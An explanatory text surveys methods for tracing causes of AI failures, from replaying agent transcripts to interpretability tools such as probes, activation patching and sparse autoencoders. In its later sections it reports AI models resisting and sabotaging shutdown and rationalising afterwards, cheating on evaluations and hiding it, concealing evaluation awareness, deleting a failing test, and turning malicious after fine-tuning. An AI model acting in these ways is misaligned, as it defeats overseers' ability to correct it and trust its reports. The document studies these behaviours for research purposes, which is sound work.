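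The world outside the agent changes too, and a week later a website may have different prices or no longer exist. Who&When Pro replays saved results up to the injected mistake, which works because the agent makes the same requests as before. Once a step is changed, though, the agent may open a page that nobody saved. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that some actions are also irreversible. An investigator can't repeatedly send a customer the same email to see what happens next. *Causal Agent Replay* avoids the problem by using imitation tools, so its results depend on how closely those tools match the real ones.

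The computation needed rises steeply with the length of the run. Resampling each step of a 156-step run 20 times, and continuing to the end each time, takes about 245,000 steps, equivalent to 1,570 runs of the original length. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, use a shorter test. They change what the model sees at one step, ask it for that decision several times and stop there. This shows whether the change improves the decision, but not whether the better decision would have made the run succeed. Another way to reduce the computation is to have a judge shortlist a few steps and re-run only those. With 20 candidates instead of 156, the same experiment would take roughly an eighth as many steps.

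### When there is no single step

Judges may score badly partly because the right answer is uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues had different people annotate the same run, the annotators named the same responsible role in 66% of comparisons but the same step in only 40%. In 38% of comparisons, the steps they named were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements and removed 60 runs, mostly because the evidence was unclear or the label inadequate. Even so, a judge that disagrees with the final label may have given the same answer as a careful person.

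The failed trip shows how this can happen. The agent recorded five misread prices, in steps 73 to 77, as part of a single output. The label is step 73, the first of them, but the lodging in the final plan comes from step 74, so correcting step 73 alone might have changed nothing.

Some failures have no moment at which they became inevitable. Naagarajan and Streif looked for the first change to the customer database after which the correct result was out of reach. They found one in only 66 of 596 failed runs. In most of the others, the agent gave up when it could still have finished the job, and the label goes by convention to the step where it gave up. That step is usually near the end, so a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on these runs. On the failures with a confirmed point of no return, the rule does about as well as chance. Naagarajan and Streif propose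 subtracting the accuracy of the best rule of this kind from every method's score:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule that uses only a step's position

None of the tested methods showed a gain on runs where the agent gave up, although several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

Other failures have several adequate fixes. Suppose one agent gives an ambiguous instruction, a second misreads it and a third fails to notice the mistake. Correcting any of the three steps would prevent the failure, and choosing the earliest is only a convention. If two agents each make a mistake that would ruin the result by itself, like the lightning and the match in the forest fire, the run may have no decisive error.

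A developer can still use a list of the corrections that worked. For the failed trip, one repair would be to make the accommodation agent record whether a price is per night or for the whole stay, which corrects the error where it began. Another would be to have the checking agent recalculate the total from the original listings. This could also catch other agents' mistakes, but it would add work to every trip.

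## Can the cause be found inside a trained neural network?

Re-running a transcript can locate the step where an agent went wrong, but a neural network produces each step, just as one produces each steering command in an end-to-end car. A developer can inspect every number that went into such an output but can't read those numbers like code. Uber's engineers could find and change the rule that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions because programmers had written it. A network's weights come from training, which adjusts millions or billions of them together until the outputs improve, and a single weight can affect the response to almost any input.

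### Counting active neurons

Testers first tried to carry code coverage over to networks. A network consists of *neurons*, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes on a number, its activation. Counting executed lines of code says little here, because the program performs much the same arithmetic for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed *neuron coverage*:

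neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, as the counterpart of statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. DeepXplore searches for inputs that activate neurons earlier tests missed and also make several networks disagree. If two networks classify the same picture differently, at least one is wrong, so the test can detect an error without anyone supplying the right answer.

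A standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that neuron coverage could reveal gaps in testing. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost every neuron, and reports that unusual inputs still caused faulty behaviour after coverage reached 100%. Coverage also depends heavily on the network and the threshold. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage has only a limited correlation with a network's robustness, its resistance to small changes in its input.

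Researchers then proposed finer measures. One, explained in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), divides the range of values that each neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts activations outside that range. A third, *surprise adequacy*, measures how unusual a test input is compared with the training data. These measures can help testers choose varied inputs, but they don't explain behaviour. Pictures of stop signs might activate every neuron in the guidebook's car, and the tester would still not know that the car stops for a shade of red.

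### Heat maps

A *saliency map* takes an input and one of the network's outputs, and colours the parts of the input that most affected the output. The simplest version measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly:

saliency of a pixel = |∂ output / ∂ pixel|

The analysis that found PilotNet steering by features beside the road used a map of this general kind. Such maps are quick to compute and easy to read, but some depend little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones, which should completely change any map that explains learned behaviour. Plain gradient maps passed this check, but a popular method called guided backpropagation failed because its maps still showed the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector would.

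Even a heat map that passes shows where the important pixels are, but not what the network detected in them. A bright patch on the red truck in the roundabout could mean that the network responded to the truck's colour or that it responded to an obstacle. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) lists further problems. Heat maps display lighting and weather badly because these have no particular location. Some internal units respond to everything except a certain object. In one driving network, the structure of the image-processing layers tended to produce high scores in the centre of the picture, which could hide the real signal.

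### Probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from the activations in one layer of a network. It is trained on thousands of recorded sets of activations, each labeled, for example, "pedestrian ahead" or "no pedestrian". The probe learns a weight for each neuron and adds up the weighted activations to make its prediction. If it is accurate on new examples, the layer contains that information.

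Probing can narrow down a failure much as a log does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its probes could recover the link between the instruction and the scene with over 99% accuracy, so the researchers looked for the problem further along the network, in the part that produces actions.

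Finding information with a probe does not show whether the network uses it. A network might carry the colour of every passing car through all its layers without the colour affecting the steering. If a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

### Activation patching

Researchers can test whether a part of the network matters by changing it. One way is *activation patching*, a counterfactual re-run in which the change is made inside the network. Suppose a driving network gives a braking score of 0.9 at a junction when the light is red and 0.1 when it is green.

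1. Run the network on the red-light picture and save its activations.
2. Run it on the green-light picture, but replace the activations at one place with the saved ones.
3. Let the later layers compute their results from the mixture.
4. Measure how far the score moves towards its red-light value.

effect = (patched score − green score) / (red score − green score)

If the patched score is 0.7, the effect is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, so patching this place recovers 75% of the difference between the two runs' scores. If patching a place leaves the score at 0.1, that place has no effect by itself. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses patching to test how instructions affect the part of a robot model that generates movements.

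The direction of the patch matters when either of two places in the network is enough to trigger braking, just as either the lightning or the match was enough to start the forest fire. Patching one red-light value into the green run then makes the car brake, but patching one green-light value into the red run changes nothing. If braking needs both places, patching one red-light value into the green run changes nothing, but patching one green-light value into the red run stops the car from braking. Patching in both directions is therefore worthwhile, although mixing two runs can put the network in a state that no real picture would produce.

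Patching every place separately takes many runs. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together:

estimated effect = slope of the output with respect to the activation × change in the activation

The estimate can be badly wrong where the output does not change linearly with the activation. If the braking score is capped at 1 and one activation is far larger than needed to reach that cap, a tiny change in the activation leaves the score at 1. The slope and the estimate are then both zero, even though removing the activation entirely might lower the score to 0.4. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore use the estimate only to make a shortlist, which they check by actual patching.

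### From neurons to features

Patching identifies a location in the network but not what that location represents. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because of *superposition*. A network can represent more quantities than it has neurons, so each quantity is spread over several neurons and each neuron helps represent several quantities.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a second, smaller network that learns a dictionary of *features*, each a direction in the space of activations, and rebuilds every recorded set of activations x from a few of them:

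x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Here u₁ to uₘ are the directions, α₁ to αₘ are the strengths of the features, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with a robot arm moving down towards a bowl. Three of the six features are active: "arm approaching the bowl" at 0.8, "gripper closing next" at 1.2 and "arm going down next" at 0.5.

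The autoencoder does not name the directions it finds. Usually a person looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common, but that description may not hold for other inputs. Ahmed and colleagues instead choose a list of concepts in advance. They keep a name only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is strongly active, including on runs not used to choose the name.

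Rebuilding also loses information. When Motzkus and Bernhard inserted an autoencoder into a driving network, the network's overall driving score fell from 0.524 to 0.496 with no other change. A dictionary can also memorise particular scenes. Ahmed and colleagues report that researchers in an earlier study of robot models classed at most one feature in ten as general. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how those researchers trained the autoencoder and named the features. Two of Ahmed and colleagues' own dictionaries, trained from different random starting points, shared 81% to 83% of the named features.

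Some researchers doubt that a separate dictionary is always necessary. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, and that they can be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods can.

An *attribution graph* connects features into a path from input to output. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a model naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Researchers build the graph from a substitute model whose features imitate part of the original network, so the graph can miss anything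 the substitute does not reproduce. It also does not explain why the model's attention moved information from one word to another. The researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Why bad car advice led to crime

In 2025, researchers found that *fine-tuning* GPT-4o (training it further) on code with security holes made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

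Researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Copies of GPT-4o trained on the incorrect answers became broadly malicious, while those trained on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

Wang and colleagues traced the change as follows.

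1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran the original model and the fine-tuned copies on 44 test questions and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether its answers became malicious. For the strongest candidates, they also subtracted the direction in the malicious copies to see whether their answers improved. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects.
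4. They read the texts that activated these ten features most.

The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions by assigning it a role. The rise in its activation perfectly separated the malicious copies from the others they examined. Several of the remaining features involved sarcasm.

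One proposed explanation is that the original training text taught the model to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones. Imitating a bad character makes incorrect answers more likely, so fine-tuning on incorrect answers strengthens that imitation, and the character's other behaviour appears too. References to a "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models trained to give bad answers, which fits this explanation.

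Adding and subtracting the feature gives good evidence that it can control malicious behaviour, but the evidence that fine-tuning works mainly through this feature is weaker. Adding it led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, even though most of the training data contained factual errors. One of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full behaviour of any fine-tuned copy. Wang and colleagues also selected only features that had risen, which left out any that fine-tuning had weakened. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning other models weakened features for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant. Most of the features that changed strongly had no obvious connection with alignment.

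If the persona existed before any harmful fine-tuning, researchers should be able to find it at that stage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this and compares the effects of changing the persona with those of random controls. This is stronger evidence that the persona is a cause than finding it in a model that is already malicious.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They knew the bad behaviour in advance, could produce it on demand and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. Someone investigating an ordinary commercial model may have none of these advantages.

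### Which training examples were responsible?

*Training-data attribution* means trying to identify which training examples produced a behaviour. The most direct method applies the but-for test by removing some examples, training the model again and comparing its behaviour with the original model's.

Wang and colleagues did this with whole groups of examples. They kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers. Malicious behaviour appeared once about 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or about 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic-persona feature had already risen noticeably when 5% of the answers were bad, while the malicious-behaviour score was still zero. This is fairly direct evidence that the bad answers caused the change, though it doesn't identify any particular answer as the cause.

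A successful repair is weaker evidence of the cause. Training a malicious copy on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of its malicious behaviour, but so did training it on a similar number of correct answers about health. The original fault was in the code, so the health answers cannot have worked by correcting it.

Testing all 6,000 examples separately would require 6,000 rounds of training. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. If L is the loss, a measure of the model's error, then removing training example z from a set of n changes the loss on a test case t by approximately

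(1/n) · ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients ∇L(t) and ∇L(z) describe how the errors on the test case t and the training example z change with the weights. H describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained weights. The estimate is large when learning from z moves the weights in a direction that strongly affects the error on t.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, found that estimates of the effect of removing a training example closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. The formula assumes that removing an example shifts the weights only slightly from a well-defined best solution. A deep network has many good solutions, and retraining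 it on identical data with a different random seed can lead to a different one.

Researchers therefore often test these methods on groups of examples. They retrain a model on many random subsets of the data and check how well the estimates predict the differences in its behaviour. Groups also make more sense for a case like emergent misalignment. With thousands of bad answers in the data, removing any one would probably change almost nothing, so a but-for test of single examples would wrongly rule them all out as causes.

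### A car ahead and a traffic light

Motzkus and Bernhard studied GTRS, an end-to-end driving network that scores many possible paths for collision risk, progress, obedience to traffic lights and other criteria. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer just before the scoring and grouped its features by the scenes that activated them. One group responded to a car directly ahead. They then replaced each shortlisted feature's activation with its average value and measured how each score changed.

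The car-ahead features affected the collision scores, as they should, with a much larger effect for paths that would hit the car. But they also affected the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard's explanation is that a car close in front often means a junction or a red light in the training data, so the network learned to use the car as evidence about the light. The patching supports the claim that the network uses this connection, but the connection's origin in the training data is still an inference. They could test it by retraining the network on data without the association.

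The network scored almost perfectly on traffic lights, so a test of its results would not have revealed the problem. The problem might appear only when a driver ahead runs a red light.

One feature had a negative influence on several scores, and two others were closely related to it. Motzkus and Bernhard also tried to repair the network by setting all three features to zero, and they evaluated the paths that it then chose.

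| Measure (higher is better) | Autoencoder inserted | Three features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying within the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The overall score also exceeded the original network's 0.524. The car drove more cautiously and made less progress. The researchers had chosen the three features for their effect on the scores, not because they understood what the features represented, so the repair did not depend on explaining the bad driving. It also left the link between the car ahead and the traffic light in place. Switching off three random features for comparison would help show how much the choice of features mattered.

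In a second network, iPad, removing the rear camera's images changed none of the features. The network had learned to drive without that camera. A developer would want to know this before relying on the network to detect traffic from behind.

Features can also reflect something other than the scene. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, found groups of features that indicated with 98.3% accuracy whether the route went left, right or straight. But their network receives the route as an input, so this mainly shows that the features preserve that input. When they recombined pictures, routes and recent movements, the picture alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. A feature that is active at red lights might therefore be responding to the car's deceleration.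 To check, they edited only the picture, for instance by changing a traffic light, and some features responded consistently. Strengthening or weakening individual features also changed the planned steering and braking in predictable ways.

### Why did the gripper close?

Robots are a harder test because the investigator has to explain individual failures. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) claims to be the first attempt to apply these language-model methods to large robot models. Ahmed and colleagues have since built a monitor, MIND. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the network misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. MIND reports an early closure if the network's "gripper closing next" feature is active and its "gripper near the bowl" feature is not.

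Ahmed and colleagues first held the features at a high value to check whether they affected movement. In OpenVLA, an open robot model, this worked for 12 of 14 movement features, raising the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In another model, π0.5, the arm moved the opposite way. Raising the feature for movement in one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, even though the feature predicted the movement correctly. An engineer therefore cannot tell from even an accurate name which way to adjust a feature.

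In simulation with π0.5, MIND detected 99% of failures and raised a false alarm in 3% of successful attempts. Its explanations were much less reliable. It named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA, a third of cases for π0.5, and 3 of 8 cases on a physical robot. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well in simulation. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wrong explanations on the list of concepts, which does not cover every phase of a task.

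MIND reports the features that differ most from a successful attempt, but some of these may have changed because the attempt was already failing. Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether correcting a reported feature during a failure would have made the attempt succeed, as the but-for test requires.

### How much can anyone explain?

Many researchers hoped to go further and understand every mechanism in a whole network. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that this is probably impossible, because a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that causal theories have always led to new techniques in science and engineering, and compares working without such theories to studying epidemics without genetics.

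The leading research groups have moved towards narrower questions. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it can measure progress. Anthropic's team had also aimed to understand networks fully, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now concentrates on work likely to help within 18 months. This includes detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its output and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

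Lindsey gives two practical reasons for looking inside a model. First, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to explain why. Second, newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so investigators may learn less from reading it. One of the team's newer tools, the *J-lens*, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

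Explaining part of a network seems a reasonable aim for finding causes. Wang and colleagues explained only a small part of GPT-4o, but they could compare a malicious copy with a harmless one and look for what had changed. A complete account would have included millions of features that were the same in both.

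## Can an AI agent's own account explain what it did?

The easiest way to find out why an AI agent did something is to read the reasons it wrote down, or to ask it. For example, the agent that deleted a failing test instead of repairing the program might have written, just before deleting the test, that it was outdated, and might give the same reason when a reviewer asks later.

The first statement could have influenced the deletion. A language model generates each piece of text based on what came before, so reasoning written before an act (often called a *chain of thought*) can affect what the model does next. An explanation given afterwards cannot have caused the act, and the model composes it largely from the transcript, much as an outside judge would.

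Either statement can be plausible without being faithful. "The test was outdated" sounds sensible even if the model deleted the test because its training had rewarded programs that pass their tests. A faithful explanation can also be wrong about the world. If the model deleted the test because it took the test to be outdated, the explanation is faithful even if the test was current.

Models' later explanations of their actions have often been unreliable when they did something wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models rarely admitted to cheating when asked, and did not flag it in their reasoning either. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model tried to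 get into the institute's test infrastructure.

### Planting a hint

To test whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer. The standard method is to plant it.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to C, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer.
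4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions relying on the hint.

The result is a reveal rate:

reveal rate = (switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

If 80 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of them, the rate is 25%. Some answers would have switched by chance, so researchers also have to estimate how often that happens.

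Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. When the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

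They also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to give that answer in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

When the reveal rate is low, one transcript that doesn't mention an influence is weak evidence that the influence was absent from that run, but reading many transcripts can still show that an influence recurs. At a reveal rate of 25%, a reader will miss the influence in three out of four runs it affects. Over ten such runs, if they are independent, the chance of at least one mention is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. At a reveal rate of 2%, that chance is only 18%.

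The hint test has limits too. A hint may prompt the model to look for a real argument for C, and that argument may contribute to the answer. Multiple-choice questions also often need little written working, whereas an agent on a long task may have to write down intermediate results to use them, which would make its reasoning more informative.

In more recent AISI tests, cited in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Not all of this gap is necessarily concealment, because a model may be able to recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some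 faster than the AISI team had expected.

### Cars that state a reason

Some driving systems now write a reason before they choose a path. Nvidia's Alpamayo models produce a sentence such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains how the sentence connects to the driving. A vision-language model receives camera images, the car's recent movements and a text prompt, and writes the sentence. A second network, the action expert, then turns random noise step by step into acceleration and steering values. At each layer, it uses the vision-language model's stored internal results for the sentence and everything before it, including the images.

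The action expert can therefore use the written reason or ignore it and rely on the images. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that Nvidia used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to keep the written reasons consistent with the driving. Consistency alone would not show that the reason controls the path, since both could follow from the same images.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the reasoning of four driving models controls their planned paths. They kept the images the same, edited the model's reasoning and had it plan again. Since any rewording might shift the path slightly, they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase of the original reasoning. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The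 table gives average shifts in metres.

| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

The ORION results come from a different set of scenes. Telling ORION to do something else had no more effect than paraphrasing its instruction. Removing the text moved AutoVLA's path more than changing the text's meaning did, so the presence of text seems to matter more than most of its content.

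Alpamayo-1.5 behaved differently. Deleting its stated reason changed almost nothing, but a false reason moved the path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. One explanation is that the action expert relies mainly on the images and uses the sentence as a second source. That would be sensible, because a car whose cameras show a pedestrian should not speed up when an inserted sentence says the road is clear. But the sentence would then give only part of the reason for the path.

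Manalu and colleagues then left the reasoning unaltered and checked whether the car ended up on the left or right when its reasoning gave that direction. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance. The measure is crude, since a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend may still end up to the right of where it started. AutoVLA may also have scored high because its reasoning and its path both follow the driving instruction it receives as input.

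Manalu and colleagues tested a version of Alpamayo-R1 that had not received the reinforcement learning Nvidia describes, so the result does not contradict Nvidia's claim. But Alpamayo-1.5 had received reinforcement learning, and its stated direction was no more reliable.

In another experiment, the researchers erased the object that a model had given as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new reasoning consistently stopped citing the object, which is good evidence that the text responds to the scene. The planned path did not always change with the reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its planned path stayed almost the same.

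In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker connection in a single scene, where contradictory reasons did not change Alpamayo-1.5's path. One scene can show that the model's path sometimes does not depend on its stated reason, but not how often this happens. They also asked 13 models questions about what was causing a car's behaviour and found almost no correlation between correct answers and accurate paths (r = −0.1). Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, though its score may be low partly because answers the software could not interpret counted as wrong. A model seems able to plan a reasonable path without being able to answer questions about causes, so a good answer is weak evidence about how it drives.

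### A reason the planner has to use

Engineers can instead build the explanation into the decision. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (MIT News, September 2026) describes how the robotaxi developer Motional and researchers at MIT did this with CW-Net. CW-Net sits in the middle of the planning network and converts the network's internal results into named concepts, such as "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner must then choose a path based on those concepts. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes and also trained it to imitate the original planner's driving.

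Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, calls these explanations causally faithful because the concepts determine what the planner does. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. An engineer needs to know both that the planner was acting on this concept and that the concept didn't match the road.

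In the second example, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner was taking him into account. CW-Net's display indicated that the planner was not. It had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had stopped the car. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded a safe stop each time.

Designing the planner this way gives a stronger guarantee than asking a model to write an explanation, but only for the planner. The display could not have named the emergency system as the cause, so the driver could infer only that something other than the planner had stopped the car. If the planner detected a stopped vehicle on an empty road, the engineers would still have to examine the network or its training data to find out why. The guarantee also depends on accurate labels. The label "close to cyclist" would be misleading if the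 network also used that value to carry other information.

### Why did the models resist shutdown?

Reading an agent's reasoning can still suggest a cause that an experiment can test. Researchers did this in a dispute over language models that avoid being shut down.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs so that it could finish the problems, while Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never did. Three OpenAI models sometimes still resisted after Palisade told them to allow the shutdown. One of them, codex-mini, resisted in 47% of runs even when it was also told to comply before finishing the task.

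*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) presents the full study, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes resisted shutdown. The highest rate of interference despite an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97% of trials (confidence interval 96% to 98%), but rates differed greatly between models.

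Wording made a large difference. Stronger and clearer instructions generally reduced resistance. Surprisingly, models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, than in the user's message. In the 2025 experiments, resistance rose substantially when Palisade added that the model would never run again.

Palisade also asked the models to explain their behaviour. They often admitted what they had done and said they needed to finish the task. Some falsely claimed they had been instructed to override the shutdown. When the instruction to allow shutdown came from the user, models often said they had ignored it because the developer's instructions took priority. If that were the cause, moving the instruction to the developer's message should have reduced resistance. Resistance increased instead, so the explanation was probably a rationalisation.

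### A hypothesis from the model's reasoning

Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated the same behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro later that year. They read what the model wrote immediately after the shutdown warning. In a version where the instructions told the model in advance to comply, each time it failed to do so its reasoning was about finishing the main task or saving its progress. The team hypothesised that the model could not determine which of two instructions took priority.

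They then tested this by changing the instructions and running each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that would trigger the shutdown.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it should comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
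| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

This standard is stricter than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage. Many of the non-compliant runs involved attempts to submit answers early or save them. With 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate under these exact conditions is about 0.3%. The same clear instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

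The experiment is much better evidence than the reasoning that suggested it, but it changed more than one thing at once. The successful instructions also told the model to keep requesting tasks, because it had sometimes stopped responding as a way to accept a shutdown. That addition may account for some of the rise from 84% to 100%.

### What the two sides disagree about

The DeepMind team concluded that unclear instructions explain the behaviour in this setting better than a survival drive does. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but argued that the setting is too sensitive to wording to measure one. They think the main danger is an accident in which an agent does harm because nobody specified what should take priority.

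Critics reply that this explanation describes their original concern. An agent that is shut down cannot finish its task, so almost any task gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. On this view, the models acted on that reason, and clearer instructions outweighed it in one case but did not remove it. Developers cannot write an exception for every harmful act that might help with some task. The agent also doesn't need a lasting wish to survive, because each new task could give it the same reason to avoid shutdown.

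A member of the DeepMind team answered that a goal given in the instructions differs crucially from one that persists across situations. If developers can set an agent's goals and limits in plain language, and the agent reliably gives the limits priority, the worst outcomes become much easier to prevent.

Palisade's results make it harder to accept unclear instructions as a complete explanation. Its strongest wording said that allowing shutdown should take priority over any other instruction, yet OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own version of the test and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. This supports the claim that wording matters, but it also suggests that a model may not comply with an instruction that seems clear.

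The two sides can agree on the run-level cause, which is that the unfinished task led Gemini to resist in these runs. They disagree about the design-level cause, meaning what in the model's training produced this response, and about how far the response extends. A third proposal is that training on automatically graded tasks has left models acting as if a hidden grader were scoring them. When a researcher told models that they would earn points for allowing the shutdown, adding "you will never run again" did not noticeably increase resistance.

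Several observations would help to separate these readings:

- **Shutdown with no task at stake.** A drive to survive should produce resistance even after the work is done. DeepMind's last condition found none, which counts against such a drive in this setting.
- **A general rule in new situations.** If one instruction to put human control first worked across many unfamiliar tasks, it would support the DeepMind team's optimism. If each situation needed its own exception, the critics would have the better case.
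- **A goal from training.** Researchers could train a goal into a model and give it no task in its instructions. Resistance would then be hard to blame on two conflicting instructions.
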